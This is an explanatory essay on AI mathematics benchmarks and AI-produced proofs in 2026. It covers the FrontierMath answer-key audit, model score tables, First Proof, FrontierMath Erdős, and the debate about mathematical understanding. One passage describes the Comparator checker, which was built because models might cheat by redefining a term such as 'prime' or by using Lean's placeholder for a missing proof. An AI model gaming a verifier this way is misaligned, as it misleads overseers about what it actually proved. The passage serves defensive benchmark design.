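In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and that another was misworded. It corrected the second problem and reran it on every model that had scored over 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Epoch AI also found that one of the public sample problems was misworded. Several models had correctly answered that problem as written, but their answer did not match the key.

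OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to the Chinese technology news site 量子位, known in English as QbitAI (量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026)). Epoch AI began its own audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the changes made on 12 June:

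| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The audit changed or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A slip anywhere in a long calculation can make the answer key wrong, because the test accepts only one exact answer.

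Human reviewers probably missed so many errors because redoing a research-level problem from scratch can take days. Strong models can do this quickly and repeatedly, and if they keep agreeing on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key is worth rechecking. But this method works best on problems that models can already solve, so it could miss errors in the hardest ones.

Physics tests have similar faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 apparent mistakes by models on three sets of problems drawn from public sources. They blamed the test or its grader for 148 of them and the model for four. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47% to 79%. Such errors matter more as models improve. A few wrong answer keys hardly affect the score of a model that fails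 98% of a test, but they may account for most of the failures of a model that can solve nearly everything.

### Why scores rose but rankings held

Epoch AI found that nearly every model scored higher on v2, while the rankings stayed similar. A simple example shows why. Suppose that 42% of the answer key is wrong, that no model gets credit on those problems, and that each model is equally good at the faulty problems and the sound ones:

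| Problems the model can really solve | Score with the faulty key | Score with the corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 90% |
| 60% | 35% | 60% |
| 30% | 17% | 30% |

The faulty answer key lowers every score by the same proportion, so the models' ranking doesn't change. Correcting it raises the highest scores by the most points, which widens the gaps between models.

The Tier 4 results fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 unpublished v1 problems in OpenAI's test. On v2, which has 41 unpublished problems, it scored about 75%, or 31 problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath’s toughest problems*. If GPT-5.5 solved the same 17 again and all 12 corrected problems, it would reach 29, so the corrections could explain nearly all of the rise. The weaker GPT-5 Pro rose only from six problems to eight.

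The audit also undermines the ceiling of about 70% that Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 for the models of the time. Back then, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had not been solved by any model. The audit later found faults in 128 of the 300 problems, also 43%.

These can't be exactly the same problems, because a model sometimes gets credit on a faulty one, for example by making the same mistake as the problem's author. But the overlap is probably large. That would partly explain why GPT-5's score levelled off below 50%, because extra attempts don't help when the answer key is wrong.

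### Scores on v2

Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 when v2 came out. More models have results on Tier 4. The table combines scores from Epoch AI with The Decoder's figure for GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 Sol score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Tier 4 (v2) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (released October 2025) | June | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | June | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 88% |
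| Qwen3.8-Max | August | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by September | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 95.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 78.0% |

GPT-5 Pro's score shows that most of the past year's progress was real. GPT-5 Pro was scored on the same corrected test as the other models, and the best score rose from about 20% to 100% within a year of GPT-5 Pro's release.

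The order of the top models is less certain. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI advertised at 98%, missed one and Claude Fable 5 missed five. The standard error on a score of 88% is about five points. Epoch AI also reports each model's score at its best setting, which was medium effort for GPT-6 Astra, and picking the best of several runs raises scores slightly. The test still separates weaker models, such as Mistral Large 4 at 26.8% and Grok 4.7 at 17.1%.

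GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, had seen models solve his other problems with numerical shortcuts, but 量子位 reports that he found this model's approach quite close to his own. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score is also reassuring about the answer key, since the model could hardly have matched every answer if many were still wrong.

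OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra caused a smaller dispute over a rival's score. According to TNW, Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five results after publication. It lowered Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. On 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI said that scores on most tests vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. That could explain the changes, but Epoch AI's own result for Fable 5.1 was 87.8%, matching the figure OpenAI first published. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

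### How long people expected the test to last

Models have improved on FrontierMath faster than expected. In 2024, Terence Tao thought the hardest problems in the original set might resist AI for several years. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and the page of sample problems said some problems might stay unsolved by AI for decades. About 14 months later, models had solved every problem in the tier.

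Forecasts made only months beforehand were also too low. On the prediction site Manifold, people bet on the best Tier 4 score any AI system would reach by the end of 2026 (Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*). After GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, bettors put the chance of a best score below 70% at 57% and the chance of 90% or more at 4%.

Faulty problems had led these forecasters to underestimate how good the models already were. Errors in 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems made a score of 90% on v1 practically impossible. GPT-5.5 scored 35% on v1 in April but turned out in June to be capable of about 75%.

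## How far is solving set problems from doing research mathematics?

Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author worked out beforehand, so a solver can assume that an answer exists and that known methods can reach it. Research mathematicians can't assume either. The Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 statement about polynomials, was disproved in July 2026, so every earlier attempt to prove it was bound to fail. Some other statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

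Research also usually has to end in a proof, and somebody has to choose the question, whereas a benchmark normally supplies it. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems that mathematicians now use to test AI, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that people admired him as much for his questions as for his theorems.

### What models contributed in late 2025

In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his proofs about quantum computing. The model's first answer was wrong, and Aaronson told it why. After about half an hour of further attempts, it suggested a function that made the proof work. Aaronson had chosen the question and could tell the wrong answers from the right one.

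A month later, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. He was relying on erdosproblems.com, where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks the problems. But "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers.

That was still useful, because a forgotten solution helps hardly anyone. Bloom's site had been turning up old solutions before AI tools were used. It changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of these changes came from rediscovering work done years earlier.

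Over the following months, AI tools helped get about 100 more problems marked as solved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes most of this help as advanced literature search. In many cases, though, models combined known theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

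### Famous problems in 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, the first AI solution to impress mathematicians widely. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős conjectured that for any positive δ, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) when n is large enough. The disproof shows that for some fixed positive δ, arbitrarily large sets of points reach n^(1+δ). The Decoder reports that human researchers adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

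The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to move every point to a new position. One example is (x, y) → (x, y + x²). A map's determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around that point. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (x, y) → (x, y − x²), reverses the first. The conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

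On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had found. Such a counterexample is easy to check. A computer can calculate the determinant, and the map has no inverse if it sends two different points to the same place. Mathematicians had confirmed the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis took much more checking. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on one vertical line, where the real part is 1/2. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof. The positions of these zeros determine how much the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. If they all lie on the line, the error is at most about x^(1/2), ignoring smaller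 factors. When x is 10^16, that is about 100 million, out of some 280 trillion primes.

In October, an OpenAI model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to about x^(7/8), or 100 trillion in the same example. The mathematician Frank Calegari called this a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a full proof, and released 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

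These were the best known of many such cases. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

### Why successes don't give a success rate

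The count covers problems that somebody solved. It doesn't reveal how many attempts failed, so it can't show how likely a model is to solve a given problem. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao named four shortcomings of the evidence from such announcements, which Adamczewski and Bloom list:

- **Reporting bias.** Companies announce successes but not failures. On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, which it had found with an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success, as quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The announcement didn't give their number, as Willison (2026) pointed out.
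- **Costs.** Companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used. OpenAI said that each of the ten solutions had cost less than $2,000, but this leaves out the problems it failed to solve.
- **Human help.** Mathematicians may have guided the model. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Nobody can tell from this how far Claude would have got alone.
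- **Contamination.** Part of a solution may already exist in the literature. The ten Erdős problems of October 2025 are an extreme case. More often a model combines known techniques in a new way, which is also how much human research works.

Leaving out failures can greatly change the apparent success rate and cost per solution. If OpenAI tried only the ten problems it solved, its success rate was 100% and each solution cost less than $2,000. If it spent $2,000 on each of 200 problems and solved only those ten, its success rate was 5% and each solution cost an average of $40,000.

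OpenAI disclosed more about its next release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had tried. That is a success rate of 9%, or about 6% if only the 63% of results that OpenAI counted as full solutions are included.

The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result, including failures, was about $1,000 to $11,000. The proof about the zeta function's zeros is an exception, since OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for it.

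Only 42% of the results in the release came with a complete Lean proof, and only ten proofs came with the prompts OpenAI used. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. Outsiders also couldn't test other companies' models on the same 4,000 problems under the same conditions.

### First Proof

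Controlled tests address most of these shortcomings by fixing the problems in advance and reporting every failure. A group of 11 mathematicians started one such test, First Proof, in February 2026. Its problems come from mathematicians' own research, and many resemble lemmas, the smaller results used to prove a main theorem. The contributors have already solved each problem but haven't published the proof or posted it online.

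| Round | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anyone could attempt the ten problems for a week | The best systems, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, solved about half |
| June 2026 | The organisers ran four systems | At least one system passed on 7 of 10 problems |
| October 2026 | The organisers ran five systems for 24 hours, without human help | The best system solved 9 of 10, and every problem had at least one correct solution |

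Experts grade the proofs much as journal referees would. In June, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and two or three people read each one. They judged novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. This assesses more than a right-or-wrong check does, but the organisers have to repeat all the work for each new system.

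ProofCouncil, a harness that calls GPT-6 Astra many times, won in October by solving nine problems for $1,888. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. The two extra solutions cost over $900 each, compared with about $5 each for the first seven. The organisers worry that mathematicians without money for computation could be shut out of basic research. An entry based on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every solution it submitted.

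ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. Each round had only ten problems, all new, so part of that gain could be chance or easier questions. But both systems also became much cheaper.

Correct proofs were often hard to use. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Weak citations make it harder to build on a result, because a mathematician needs to know which ideas are new and where the others come from. A third of ProofCouncil's responses also got a negative average score for their writing.

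All the problems in First Proof had known proofs of at most 12 pages. The set therefore includes tasks that a researcher might give a capable colleague, but not the uncertainty of working on a problem that nobody has solved.

### Open problems that a program can check

Epoch AI addressed that uncertainty in January 2026 with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Since there is no answer key, Epoch AI chose problems whose solutions a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. These solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

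The collection sorts its problems by significance, from moderately interesting results to major breakthroughs. As of spring 2026, models had solved only one of the first 15 problems, in the moderately interesting category, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it first, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The collection had grown to 50 problems by August.

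Most research questions don't fit this format because they ask for a proof of a general statement. A checking program can confirm that a proposed object works, but it can't accept a proof that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect mathematician would not score 100%. The checking programs can also be faulty. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions.

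### FrontierMath Erdős

In September 2026, Epoch AI and Bloom released FrontierMath Erdős, a test that accepts any proof or disproof written in Lean. Bloom had previously criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark because many were obscure and easy once somebody looked at them. For this test, he picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Solving any of them had to be worth a paper in a leading journal if a person had done it.

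The resulting 68 conjectures cover 65 of the 652 problems then open on Bloom's site. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. He acknowledges that the choice of problems reflects his own tastes. For example, seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where every pair has a different sum. A single new idea about Sidon sets could conceivably settle all seven.

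One of the 68 is Erdős's oldest well-known problem, which dates from 1931, when he was 18. The problem is to find how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The powers of two work, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 16 different sums, counting the empty selection. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, with a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. These two sets give fractions of 8/16 and 7/16, and the best construction mathematicians had found reached about 0.22 for large n.

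Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It could write and run code, delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but it had no internet access. Either a proof or a counterexample would settle a conjecture, so the model first had to decide which to look for.

A separate program called Comparator, whose designers assumed that models might cheat, checked the submissions. A submission could redefine a word such as "prime" to make the conjecture trivially true, or use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Comparator rejects both. It requires exactly the original statement and definitions, allows only Lean's standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof outside the model's working environment. The remaining risk is a mistake in the Lean version of the conjecture. Volunteers and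 Google DeepMind staff had already written 50 of the Lean versions. Epoch AI produced the other 18 with AI, and Bloom reviewed them.

An early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models resolved none. These were OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

GPT-6 Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247. At $300 each, the 66 failures cost $19,800, which brings the total to $20,265, or about $10,000 per resolved conjecture. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two successes. The result is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%, which corresponds to a cost of about $3,000 to $80,000 per resolved conjecture.

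The budget was also inexact, because Epoch AI calculated it using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. OpenAI hadn't yet published those of GPT-6 Astra, which turned out to be about twice as high, so most of the failed attempts had actually cost around $550. Epoch AI corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost less than $300 at the true prices. This excluded a $405 disproof of Erdős's conjecture about sets with distinct subset sums. GPT-6 Astra showed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^n, although the proof doesn't establish how large n must be.

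### What further attempts found

Epoch AI then ran GPT-6 Astra again with larger budgets and different settings. This brought the total to five of the 68:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly two-colourable network can still need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| The sums of pairs from a large set must involve many different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
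| Sets with different sums need a large number | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Certain limits on links in networks can grow at any rational rate from 1 up to 2 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per conjecture resolved. The second figure overstates the cost of a solution, because some of the money was spent solving the same conjectures again. But the repeats help in judging the benchmark scores, since two successes against none could easily be luck. GPT-6 Astra settled the first two conjectures in the table on every attempt, always for less than $300. The four other models each tried the same two and failed, so GPT-6 Astra was probably better at this kind of work.

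Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all failed. This resembles GPT-5's results on FrontierMath in 2025, when it solved some problems nearly every time and never solved most of the others. More attempts might still have solved a few of the 56, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

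The need to write everything in Lean probably lowered the scores. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 18-page version could cite a deep theorem that the Lean version had to prove from scratch. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished writing the Lean code. The test also gives no credit for partial results, such as a proof that a conjecture would imply another famous one.

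In September, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on important problems as "real but still fairly uncommon". They became more common within weeks. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) tracked on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

The 25% isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%. It combines the work of everyone who tried, with no limit on cost or attempts, and OpenAI used a newer model that didn't have to produce a Lean proof within $300. Still, 12 problems that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve in September were solved less than two months later.

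### Questions and understanding

Many mathematicians doubt that solving problems is the main part of research. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says that in his own work, finding the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them. He describes research as a search for the most basic situation that mathematicians don't yet understand, and puts problem-solving second. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) similarly describes one of his best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove", because the proof takes only a few pages once the right preliminaries are in place, but thinking of those preliminaries was difficult.

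Twenty-five Fields medallists made a related complaint on 11 September 2026 in a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as benchmarks. Bessis quotes an earlier Fields medallist, Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

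The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example of a theorem without much understanding, because mathematicians could be confident that the hypothesis was true before they could learn why from the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to turn the Lean code into readable text, but the attempt passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

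Other AI proofs have been much easier to learn from. Researchers reused the idea behind the unit distance result within a week. Bloom found GPT-6 Astra's proof about trees in networks surprisingly short and elegant, although the conjecture had been open since 1962. He restated the disproof about different sums in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He considers the proof about growth rates the hardest of the five and expects mathematicians to need some time to understand it.

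Those who think the gap is closing fast point to results like these. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October release. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Tim Santens had considered the result on the zeta function's zeros science fiction, and expects research mathematics to change massively.

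The results also count against the idea that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, according to djbinder. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

The originality of the ideas is harder to judge. The paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a new arrangement of old ones. Human proofs raise the same difficulty, so relying on known techniques doesn't by itself distinguish AI research from human research.

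Mathematicians' use of AI has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Part of the rise may reflect mathematicians becoming more open about using AI.

The two sides agree more than they first appear to. Litt's point about lemmas is partly about a skill that models already need, since a long proof of an open problem requires finding useful intermediate statements. GPT-6 Astra had to do this without human help on the Erdős conjectures. Choosing which conjecture deserves years of work is a different skill. People make that choice in First Proof, FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős, so the results can't show whether models are good at it.

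Whether humans need to understand the mathematics themselves is partly a question of values. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results could use them for many new things, some of them practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are content to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well.
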